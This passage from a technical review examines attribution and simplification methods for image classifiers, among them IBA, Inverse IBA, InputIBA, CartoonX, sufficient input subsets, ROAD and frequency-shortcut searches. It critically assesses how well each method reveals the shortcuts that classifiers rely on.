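With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.18, so the value passes about 1.18 bits. A value exactly at its mean passes 0.46 bits at the same $\lambda$. The number of bits passed is zero when $\lambda = 0$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

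On average, this formula gives an upper bound on the true information, because it uses the noise distribution in place of the overall distribution of $Z$. For example, if the layer's values follow a normal distribution and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for every image, the formula averages 0.64 bits, although $Z$ carries only 0.5 bits about $R$.

The optimisation starts with almost everything passing ($\lambda \approx 0.993$) and takes ten steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise. Adding up the bits at each location and enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a heatmap. In one example, monkeys' faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a nearby tree receives almost none. Some layers skip part of their input, which can produce a grid pattern in the heatmap, so Schulz and colleagues blur the $\lambda$ values during the optimisation.

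The heatmap depends on which label goes into the loss. Schulz and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of images correctly without the bottleneck and 98.4% with it. The optimisation used the correct label, so it could suppress evidence for other classes. With ten times the penalty, it also removed useful evidence, and accuracy fell to 42.7%. When the network misclassifies an image, the heatmap for the correct label shows what could have supported the right answer, so the label it predicted is the one to use for investigating the mistake.

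### What a score of zero bits guarantees

If a region scores zero bits, the network does not need information from that region to make its prediction, because the score is an upper bound on the true amount of information. But Schulz and colleagues caution that the network might still use the region without added noise.

This matters when features are redundant, like the token and the lettering in the earlier X-ray example. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow or grass, and a photo contains both. If passing the cow through the bottleneck takes 40 bits and the grass takes 60, the solution that uses the fewest bits keeps the cow and gives the grass a score of zero. The classifier would still label an empty meadow "cow", but an auditor who saw only the heatmap would probably conclude that it had learned the right rule.

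Schulz and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that IBA may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class, and that its heatmaps can vary slightly between runs even when there is only one object.

The guarantee has two further limits. It holds only for a score of exactly zero, but the function that produces $\lambda$ never quite reaches zero, so low scores give only approximate assurance. It also applies to locations in the hidden layer, not to pixels, so a pixel where the enlarged heatmap shows zero may still influence the answer through neighbouring locations.

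Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, address redundancy by reversing the task. Their Inverse IBA searches for the smallest part of the hidden layer whose replacement with noise destroys the prediction. With mask $\lambda$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \beta L_I - L_{CE}(Z_{\text{inv}}), \qquad Z_{\text{inv}} = \lambda\epsilon + (1-\lambda)R.$$

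The minus sign rewards a high classification loss after the deletion. If either a cow or grass is enough for the classification, the method has to delete both, so the heatmap shows both.

In one chest X-ray, Inverse IBA marked both sides of an enlarged heart. In another, experts had rated the severity of Covid-19 in six regions of the lungs from 0 to 3. IBA marked two regions with the highest rating, while Inverse IBA marked every region with that rating and one rated 1. When Khakzar and colleagues deleted equally large areas from the heart image, deleting those chosen by Inverse IBA changed the network's output more.

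They describe Inverse IBA as finding all predictive features, but whether it does depends on how the classifier combines them. If the classifier needs both a cow and grass, deleting either one destroys the prediction, so Inverse IBA may mark only the one that requires deleting less information. The table shows what each method would do in the ideal case.

| The classifier answers "cow" if it detects | IBA marks | Inverse IBA marks |
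|---|---|---|
| A cow or grass | The cheaper feature | Both features |
| A cow and grass together | Both features | The cheaper feature |

Running both methods is therefore more informative than running either alone. If grass appears in only one of the two heatmaps, that's still a reason to test whether the classifier relies on it.

### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

IBA heatmaps are blurry because a deep layer has far fewer locations than the image has pixels. An earlier layer would give a sharper picture, but the estimate of the information is less accurate there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, demonstrate this with a photo of a broom. As they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer, the overestimate grew, the optimisation removed more information, and the broom faded from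 the heatmap.

Their alternative, InputIBA, works in three steps:

1. Run IBA at a deep layer, which gives a noisy version $Z^*$ of that layer's output.
2. Find a mask and noise for the image itself that produce nearly the same distribution as $Z^*$ when the masked image passes through the network. A small generative model learns this mask by competing with a second network that tries to tell the two distributions apart.
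3. Use the masked image as the reference for counting information, in place of plain noise, and optimise a final mask over the pixels.

The resulting heatmap has the resolution of the original image, and the method doesn't require a convolutional network. It took 24 seconds for one 224 × 224 image on the VGG-16 network. However, the second step only searches for pixels that reproduce what IBA kept in the first. If IBA dropped the grass because the cow was enough, InputIBA isn't optimized to restore it, so the sharper heatmap has the same redundancy problem.

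### A simplified image for a finished classifier

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that area matters. A bright patch over a frog could reflect its outline, its texture or its green colour. Schirrmeister and colleagues developed a version of SimpleBits for trained classifiers that instead produces a simplified image, which could distinguish between these possibilities.

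The method begins by weakening the classifier. It multiplies the parameters by scaling factors $s$ between 0.8 and 0.95, which Schirrmeister and colleagues compare to forgetting. It then searches for an image with a short code that would help the weakened network recover its original prediction. Let $f$ be the original classifier, $f_s$ the weakened one, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the simplified one. For either image $u$, the gradient

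$$g(u) = \nabla_s D_{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f_s(u)\right)$$

shows how changing each scaling factor would affect the gap between the weakened network's prediction on $u$ and the original prediction on $x$. The term $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The method minimises

$$D_{\cos}\left(g(x), g(x')\right) + D_{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right) + D_{KL}\left(f_s(x)\,\|\,f_s(x')\right) - \lambda_{\text{sim}}\log p_G(x').$$

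The first term compares the directions of the gradients layer by layer. It includes only parameters for which $g(x)$ is negative, which means that restoring them would bring back the original prediction. The next two terms make the original and weakened networks respond to both images in the same way, and the last term penalizes code length.

Without the gradient term, any image that produced the right output would be acceptable, even if it did so through different parameters. The gradient term may also help when features are redundant. If the original photo activates the parameters for both cow and grass, an image that shows only the cow would match its gradient less well. Schirrmeister and colleagues did not test this.

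The optimisation adjusts the image through its code in the Glow model rather than pixel by pixel. It also applies the gradient and prediction terms to images partway between the original and the simplified version. These intermediate images still contain information from the original, so the optimisation can recover a relevant feature that it has already removed.

To test the method, Schirrmeister and colleagues simplified six CIFAR-10 photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. They looked for a likely cause of each error in the simplified image, then edited the original photograph to remove it. The edits removed black dots, the top of a tree, a circle, fine texture and, in two photographs, colour. After the edits, the classifier labelled all six correctly.

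This is stronger evidence than simplification during training provides for its candidate shortcuts, because the researchers changed the suspected feature and checked the result. But the six photographs were selected, and the paper doesn't report how often the procedure fails. It also includes unselected sets of simplified images, but gives no success rate for edits based on them.

The experiment also lacked comparison edits. A misclassified image may be close to the classifier's decision boundary, so other edits might have corrected the prediction too. Removing all the colour from a photograph is a large change and could remove several cues at once. A more convincing test would take a random sample of mistakes and compare the suggested edits with equally large edits elsewhere in the same photographs. It would also need to repeat each edit on other images of the class, since a tree top that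 causes one mistake isn't necessarily a shortcut the classifier uses regularly.

### Keeping as few pixels as possible

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, count pixels instead of bits. They choose a set of pixels $S$ to keep and fill in the rest at random, which produces a new image $y$. The *distortion* is the average change in the classifier's score $\Phi$:

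$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\right)^2\right].$$

A rate-distortion explanation is the smallest set $S$ that keeps the distortion $D(S)$ below a chosen limit. This is stricter than the earlier definition of a sufficient feature, which constrains only the average score. Distortion is based on the squared difference, so it also rises when the score varies from one random filling to the next.

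Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set even roughly close to the smallest. The proof covers the worst case, and real classifiers may be easier, but it means that practical methods have to rely on approximations. Macdonald and colleagues give each pixel a weight $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimise

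$$D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per pixel. The method estimates the distortion by calculating how the mean and variance of the random pixels change from layer to layer, which avoids running the network on thousands of random images.

For a handwritten six, the method highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On photographs, sets of individual pixels tend to look scattered and are hard to interpret. The method also penalizes every kept pixel equally, so keeping a large smooth meadow adds a larger penalty than keeping a small, finely patterned token. SimpleBits would often penalize the meadow less than the token, because Glow gives smooth areas short codes.

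### Keeping wavelets instead of pixels

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, apply the same idea to *wavelets*, which are small patterns of different sizes and positions that add up to an image. A few large wavelets can describe a smooth area, while sharp edges and fine texture need many small ones. If $h$ is the list of wavelet strengths, $F$ the function that turns such a list into an image, and $v$ random noise, the method, CartoonX, minimises

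$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\left(\Phi(x),\, \Phi\left(F(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v)\right)\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i s_i.$$

Here $d$ measures the change in the classifier's output and $\odot$ denotes multiplying the lists entry by entry. To display the result, CartoonX multiplies the wavelet strengths of a grey version of the image by the final weights $s$ and turns the products back into a picture. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) presents the general framework, which lets people choose a representation to suit their question, and applies it to audio and images.

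Because CartoonX penalizes fine detail, any that remains in its pictures is probably important to the classifier. In a photo labelled "sports car", CartoonX blurred a second vehicle and some dogs. In one labelled "basketball", it blurred the crowd but kept the player and the basket. Kolek and colleagues conclude that the blurred parts are irrelevant. As with IBA, however, the classifier might still use the crowd in a photo where the player is harder to see.

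CartoonX's grey display can hide colour shortcuts. During the optimisation, CartoonX applies the same weight to all three colour channels, so a large smooth wavelet can preserve a blue sky or a green field, but the final picture shows either one as an even patch of grey. A viewer could therefore mistake a colour shortcut, such as the blue that SimpleBits kept in images of planes, for a background that the classifier ignores.

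CartoonX also suggested explanations for some mistakes. A network had given the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog, and in the CartoonX picture he appears to be holding a baby. It labelled a dog on a leopard-print chair "Egyptian cat", apparently because the dog's head and the arm of the chair together resemble one. It labelled a man in a striped sweater "screw", and the stripes looked like a screw's thread. These are good hypotheses, but Kolek and colleagues did not test them by editing the photographs, for example by replacing the striped sweater with a plain one.

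### What to put in place of the removed part

These methods have to replace whatever they remove, and the replacement can change the explanation. Macdonald and colleagues draw random pixels from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. CartoonX fits its noise separately to the wavelets of each size in the image. When Kolek and colleagues used zeros instead, the explanations were much less meaningful.

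A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic content, but Kolek and colleagues decided against using one. With one, a missing feature might mean either that the classifier doesn't need it or that the generative model can infer it from what remains. They give the example of a generative model that always adds a car when there is a traffic light in the image.

The same problem could hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier recognises cows only by the grass around them, and a generative model has learned that cows usually stand on grass. If the method keeps the cow and removes the meadow, the generative model fills the meadow back in. The classifier still predicts "cow", so the cow seems to be sufficient even though the classifier does not use it. Filling the removed area with random noise avoids this mistake, but the resulting images are unlike the training images, and the prediction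 may change for that reason alone. Kolek and colleagues accept this drawback because they want a method whose behaviour is easier to understand.

The choice of wavelet can also introduce artifacts. Most of the wavelets that Kolek and colleagues tried gave similar results, but the simplest, the Haar wavelet, produced images made of large squares. They also show several CartoonX images that they could not interpret. It's hard to tell whether the method failed on these images or the classifier is using something that people can't recognise.

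CartoonX is also slow. It took 45 seconds for one 256 × 256 image, compared with half a second for integrated gradients, a method that calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Macdonald et al. and Kolek et al. evaluated their methods in similar ways. They ranked the parts of an image by importance, kept the top-ranked parts, filled in the rest with noise and measured the distortion, which is the change in the classifier's output. Macdonald et al. tested their pixel method on 50 images from each of two datasets, and Kolek et al. tested CartoonX on 100 ImageNet photographs. Both methods reached low distortion with fewer parts than the methods they were compared with. An advantage of this test is that it depends on the classifier. But it measures almost exactly what the two methods minimise, with the same kind of noise, so it favours them over methods with other aims. A method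 can also score well by finding one sufficient set of parts, and the test doesn't measure whether the classifier uses anything else.

### Why overlap with the object is a poor test

Many studies evaluate heatmaps by checking whether they highlight the labelled object. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. If the box contained $n$ pixels, they took the $n$ highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap and calculated the share of them inside the box. On ResNet-50, IBA scored 0.620 and the best competing method scored 0.468.

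This test assumes that the classifier uses the object. A classifier might instead recognise locomotives only by the tracks. If the box around the locomotive covers 20% of the photo, a heatmap that correctly highlights the tracks would score close to 0, a random heatmap would score about 0.2, and one that wrongly highlights the locomotive could score 1. The test would therefore rank the correct heatmap last. Schulz and colleagues use the same example at the start of their paper to explain why nobody can tell by looking whether such a heatmap is wrong, yet their box test would penalise it.

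Another test uses the classifier's output. It divides the image into tiles and replaces them with a constant value, once starting with the most important tiles according to the heatmap and once with the least important. If the heatmap is good, the output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves. The table gives results for ResNet-50.

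| Method | Share of top pixels inside the box | Tile replacement score (8 × 8 tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.491 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.536 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.565 |
| IBA | 0.620 | 0.572 |

IBA's lead over Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods above it in the table, is 0.152 in the box test but only 0.007 in the tile test. With larger tiles, Guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead. Schulz and colleagues had also chosen IBA's settings to do well on tile replacement. IBA's large lead in the box test may therefore reflect how neatly it outlines objects more than how well it identifies what the classifier uses.

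The tile test also partly protects against missed redundancy. If a heatmap marks only the cow when the grass would also be enough, replacing the cow first leaves the output high, which lowers the score.

Guided backpropagation shows that a method can be good at finding objects, and so do well on box tests, while revealing little about the classifier. Schulz and colleagues replaced a large part of the network's parameters with random values and found that the method's heatmaps hardly changed, so they can't faithfully explain what the network learned. Yet guided backpropagation did well in a related box test by Zhang and colleagues, which also counts how much of the heatmap's weight falls outside the box. It scored 0.421, above IBA at 0.356 and behind only InputIBA at 0.476.

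Medical studies have the same problem. Khakzar and colleagues compared heatmaps with boxes that experts had drawn around signs of disease on chest X-rays. They measured overlap as the area shared by the heatmap and the box divided by the total area the two cover. The average overlap was 0.114 for IBA, 0.088 for Inverse IBA and 0.189 for a version that combines IBA heatmaps from several layers. Inverse IBA scored lower than IBA even though it is meant to find more of the evidence. If some of that extra evidence lay outside the box, it would lower the score whether or not the network used it.

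Khakzar and colleagues also used the boxes to compare two networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with extra weight on the less common positive labels. The networks were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.790 and 0.788, but the average overlap was 0.024 for the first and 0.065 for the second. They conclude that the second network had learned features more relevant to disease.

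That conclusion is plausible, but it conflicts with using the same boxes to rank explanation methods. A low overlap can mean that the network uses the wrong part of the X-ray or that the heatmap is inaccurate. Ranking the methods therefore requires assuming that the network uses the diseased area, and ranking the networks requires assuming that the heatmap is accurate. For a network like the one Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals, an accurate heatmap would highlight the metal token and not overlap with any disease.

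In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) asked four physicians to judge IBA heatmaps of Covid-19 on 30 chest CT scans. In most cases the physicians preferred IBA to Grad-CAM and found that it located the diseased areas satisfactorily. Demir and colleagues also note that IBA tends to mark too small an area, which is expected because it keeps only the information needed for the prediction.

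We can't tell from these ratings whether the classifier used a shortcut outside the lungs, because Demir and colleagues removed everything outside the lungs from the heatmaps. If the classifier had relied on the scanner table or on text in the corner, the physicians would not have seen it. The classifier was also right on only 73.9% of the test scans, fewer than the roughly 77% it would have got right by always answering "Covid-19". It had learned something, since it recognised 71% of the healthy scans. But a heatmap that highlights a lesion doesn't establish that the classifier had learned to detect lesions.

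## Deleting most of each image and retraining

Deleting most of an image tests whether the small part that remains is enough for a classifier. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their CIFAR-10 networks were almost as accurate with 5% of each image's pixels as with the whole image, and so were new networks trained only on those pixels. People could hardly recognise anything in the reduced images.

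### Sufficient input subsets

A *sufficient input subset* (SIS) is a minimal set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident in its original answer when all the other pixels are masked. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, and let $x_S$ be the image with every pixel outside the set $S$ replaced by the dataset's average value. The set is sufficient if

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

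where the threshold $\tau$ was usually 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for ImageNet.

A procedure called backward selection finds such a set in two passes:

1. Starting from the full image, mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the classifier's confidence. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, and repeat until no pixels are left.
2. Starting from the fully masked image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

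The search never restores a pixel it has masked, so a smaller set may exist. It is also slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the first pass runs the network about half a million times, which takes 30 to 60 seconds. For an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels, the same pass would need about four billion runs.

Carter and colleagues therefore developed Batched Gradient SIS. It represents the mask as a list $M$, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, and calculates

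$$\nabla_M f(x \odot (1-M)).$$

This estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The method then masks the 100 pixels whose removal should raise the confidence most or lower it least. An ImageNet image takes about 900 of these steps. The final set must still pass the confidence test, but it may be larger than the one the slower search would find.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the image on average. These pixels were often outside the labelled object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 images they were concentrated near the borders, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

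The pixel locations are weak evidence for this, because they depend on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search also chose many pixels near the edges, while the slower search mostly did not. ResNet20 was an exception, with many of the slower search's pixels along the bottom border, but these moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. The border pattern on ImageNet could therefore come partly from the gradient search.

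### Accuracy with 5% or 10% of the pixels

For the main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels to survive backward selection in each CIFAR-10 image (51 pixels) and the last 10% in each ImageNet image, and set the rest to zero. The selection preserved the class the network had predicted, whether or not it was correct, so that the true label would not influence which pixels survived.

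They tested the original networks on these images, then trained new networks of the same type on masked training images and tested them on masked test images. As a control, they repeated both tests with randomly chosen pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Full images | Original network, selected pixels | Original network, random pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
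|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

The original networks' accuracy on the selected pixels is less surprising given how backward selection works. It removes pixels in whatever order best preserves the network's existing prediction, so the remaining pixels produce the same prediction almost by design. The CIFAR-10 networks were even slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, presumably because the selection also removed evidence for other classes.

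The results for random pixels show how much accuracy is possible without selecting which pixels to keep. The original networks had very low accuracy on random pixels because they had never seen images with so many pixels missing. New networks learned to classify these images, and Inception v3 reached 64.5% on ImageNet. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had reported a similar accuracy of 63.53% after retraining on a random 10% of each image, compared with 76.68% on full images and 0.5% without retraining.

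A tenth of a 299 × 299 image is about 8,940 pixels, roughly as many as in a 95 × 95 thumbnail. Spread over the whole picture, they still show the object coarsely, so a network that learns from them isn't necessarily relying on a shortcut. The 51 pixels kept on CIFAR-10 are about as many as in a 7 × 7 thumbnail, and pixel selection made a much bigger difference there.

Selection also led to lower accuracy on ImageNet than keeping random pixels. The new Inception network put the correct label among its top five answers for 83.7% of images with selected pixels and 85.4% with random ones. A likely reason is that selection keeps evidence for a single answer. If that answer was wrong, few of the remaining pixels support the right one.

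Carter and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the masked images by asking four participants to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images. The participants classified 19.2% correctly when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. Guessing would get 10% right, and people get about 94% right on the full images.

This shows that the selected pixels are hard for people to read, but not that they lie outside the object or are unrelated to it. The participants also had no examples to learn from, while the new networks had 50,000. Since people still made many mistakes when half the pixels were visible, the scattered holes probably caused part of the difficulty. Showing people randomly selected pixels as well would have measured this effect.

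### Subsets that only one network recognises

The selected pixels are specific to the network used to select them. One ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on its own subsets, which kept 5% of each image's pixels. On the same subsets, another ResNet18 trained from a different random start scored 25.8%, ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. Networks of all three types are more than 92% accurate on full images.

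Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different statistical patterns predict the labels, and that each network learns its own selection of them. The search may also contribute to the failure to transfer. There are roughly $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and ordinary training doesn't teach a network how to respond to an image that is 95% blank. Its responses to such images probably depend a good deal on its random starting point. Backward selection finds pixels that produce the desired response in one network, and there is no reason to expect another network to respond the same way. If this is the main cause, the failure is weak evidence about what the networks use in ordinary photographs.

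When Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the subsets selected using ResNet18, both ResNet20 and VGG16 reached 94.9% accuracy. The masked images therefore contain enough information to identify the class, even though networks trained on full images mostly can't use it.

A subset of pixels that is sufficient for one network may not be recognised by other networks that can do the task, so the task doesn't require any single set of pixels. An image may also contain several subsets that are each sufficient for the same network. The full SIS procedure can mask the first subset it finds and, if the network is still confident, search the remaining pixels for another. If it finds another, the first subset was not necessary even for that network. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers looked for only one subset per image, so their results don't show how often this happens.

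### When the mask reveals the label

The main objection to retraining on masked images is that the mask can reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this affects the results. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, then

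$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class that a new network can get from the masked image. The experimenter wants to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information that the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The term $I(C;M)$ is the information about the class in the mask alone, and the subtracted term is the part of it that a network can't recover from the masked image.

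Rong and colleagues give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. If the two positions are equally common and a mask removes the object, leaving a blank background, the remaining pixels provide no information about the label, but the position of the mask provides 1 bit. If the removed pixels are all black, a network can detect where the mask was, so the subtracted term is zero and the network can still label every image correctly. If the filling made the hole invisible, the subtracted term would be 1 bit and the network could do no better than chance.

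Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks of CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. The masks marked the pixels that several heatmap methods ranked as most important. With masks from one of these methods, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says that the retrained model exploits a spurious correlation between the mask and the label. Deleting pixels to test what a classifier uses can therefore introduce a new shortcut.

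These masks did not come from backward selection, but the same objection applies to the experiments by Carter and colleagues. A trained network chose the masks in those experiments, and the deleted pixels all had the same value, so their positions were easy to see. A choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can encode up to 288 bits, and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, so the positions alone could reveal the class.

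Their results also suggest that the selected pixels carry information about the original network's prediction. ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate on full images but 94.9% when trained and tested on ResNet18's subsets. Deleting 95% of an image can't add information about its class, so the improvement must come from ResNet18's choice of pixels. VGG16 also reached 94.9% on ResNet18's subsets, and both VGG16 and ResNet18 reached 92.5% on ResNet20's. In each case, the new networks were about as accurate as the network that had chosen the pixels.

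The colours of the selected pixels could also reveal the original network's prediction. If that network classifies an image as a plane, backward selection might keep mostly blue pixels, and a new network could learn to associate blue with planes without using the pixels' positions. The same concern applies to the networks that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on simplified images to plot accuracy against bits, because their simplifier also learned from the labels.

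The random-pixel control partly answers the objection. Random masks can't reveal anything about the class, so 50% to 54% on CIFAR-10 is a fair estimate of what these networks can learn from 51 randomly chosen pixels. The additional 40 points or so with selected pixels come from both leakage and a better choice of pixels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Carter and colleagues also shifted and mirrored the masked images during training, and ResNet20's accuracy hardly changed (92.3% compared with 92.5%). This suggests that exact positions were not essential, but the pattern of visible pixels largely survives such changes and could still reveal the class. Training a network on the backward-selection masks alone, without the pixel values, would test this further, but they do not report doing so.

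To improve heatmap evaluation, Rong and colleagues make the mask much harder to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) and adding a little noise. They used this method to rank eight heatmap methods twice, deleting the most important pixels first in one ranking and the least important first in the other. With a fixed filling value and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), while the new filling raised the correlation to 0.61.

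With the new filling, the rankings also hardly depended on whether the researchers retrained the network, so they stopped retraining it. This cut the time for evaluating one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The procedure, called ROAD, is still used, for example on ImageNet in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). It may be less suited to the experiments with 5% of the pixels, because most missing pixels would have no visible neighbours and the filled image would be little more than smooth blobs.

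### Removing frequencies instead of pixels

Deleting pixels is a poor way to isolate cues that spread over the whole image, such as a repeating texture or the traces left by JPEG compression. A Fourier transform expresses the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which researchers can remove one at a time. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies to fine detail. A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a class.

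Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for such sets of frequencies in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and identified the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the classification loss most. They then filtered the test images of all ten classes to keep only those frequencies, and measured how many images of the chosen class the network still recognised and how many images of other classes it now assigned to that class. If both numbers were high, they considered the frequencies a shortcut.

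This design largely avoids the leakage problem because the network isn't retrained and every image passes through the same filter, so the filter can't reveal an image's class. The table lists some of the clearest cases.

| Network | Class | Recognised, full images | Recognised, filtered images | Filtered images of other classes given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
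| ResNet18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet18 trained with altered textures | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 54.7% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42.0% |

The last column is hard to interpret, however. The network may treat the remaining frequencies as a sign of a Siamese cat, or it may default to that label when an image looks unlike anything in its training data. A network that labelled every filtered image "Siamese cat" would score 100% in both of the last two columns. If the ten classes are equally common, only about 17% of the filtered images with that label show a Siamese cat. Testing random filters of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

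Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on images passed through the filters from the ResNet18 trained on altered textures. It recognised 82% of the filtered Siamese cats and 92% of the filtered container ships, which they see as evidence that shortcuts transfer between networks. This is plausible for the cats, but the ResNet18 had recognised only 6% of the ships through the same filter, so the ship result can't show that the transformer used a shortcut the ResNet18 had learned.

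Experiments with artificial images show that networks don't always learn smooth features first. In each of four datasets, one class contained frequencies from only one band. A ResNet18 learned this class first every time, even when the band was the highest. A feature can therefore be quick to learn even if a generative model like Glow would probably need many bits to encode it.

Removing one frequency at a time can also miss redundant cues, just as altering only the token or only the lettering would in the earlier X-ray example. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore search hierarchically for sets of frequencies that work together. They divide the spectrum into large patches, try many random selections of 60% of them, and keep those with the lowest loss for each class. They then repeat this with smaller patches inside the best selections.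 After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum remains.

The search took 220 hours for a ResNet18 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method. It also found sets that the older method had missed. On the ten-class dataset, the network recognised 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen from the new sets, compared with 8% and 2% from the old ones. Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 could find visually similar patterns made of different frequencies, so here too more than one set can be sufficient.

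The newer method counts a class as subject to a shortcut if the network recognises enough of its filtered images. It does not account for how many other images receive the same label, which makes its most extreme result difficult to judge. ResNet18 recognised 66% of full images of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones. The network may well identify window screens by their fine mesh, but keeping only a few frequencies can also create stripes in any image, which the network might mistake for a mesh.

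These frequencies can help or harm a classifier, depending on the test images. The networks were generally more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on other classes, including when tested on newly collected photographs and photographs damaged by noise or blur. On paintings, cartoons and toys, which have different textures, they were less accurate on the classes with shortcuts. A texture can therefore be a reliable cue for photographs but not for drawings, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether the task includes drawings.

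### Low frequencies in texture tasks

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed frequencies before training instead of afterwards. They studied tasks in which fine patterns matter more than object shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed a few more of the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images at each step, then trained a new network.

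Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. On tissue samples, removing the best number of low frequencies raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% reached by a model that was pretrained on tissue images and has more than ten times as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%. On images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, accuracy rose by up to 40%. Results on blurred images were mixed, because networks trained without low frequencies depend more on the fine detail that blur removes.

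Şirin and colleagues also tested how much the networks relied on each frequency band. When they removed only the lowest band from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on complete images of ground fell by 28%. With images at a quarter of the original width and height, it fell by 47%. Both drops may have occurred partly because the network hadn't been trained on filtered images. But new networks trained without low frequencies did better than before, which is good evidence that the task doesn't require those frequencies.

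It is less clear that the low frequencies are shortcuts. Removing a shortcut should not normally improve accuracy on new images from the same source, and Geirhos and colleagues would classify a rule that fails on such images as overfitting rather than a shortcut. The low frequencies might still be a shortcut if they predict the label fairly well and learning them early leads networks to neglect better features. Şirin and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that the low frequencies contain shading and camera effects.

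Rescaling may also explain part of the gain. Low frequencies account for most of the variation in pixel values, so rescaling the images after removing those frequencies amplified the remaining fine detail. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on a feature when its scale increases, so the filtering may have helped by making the texture easier to learn.

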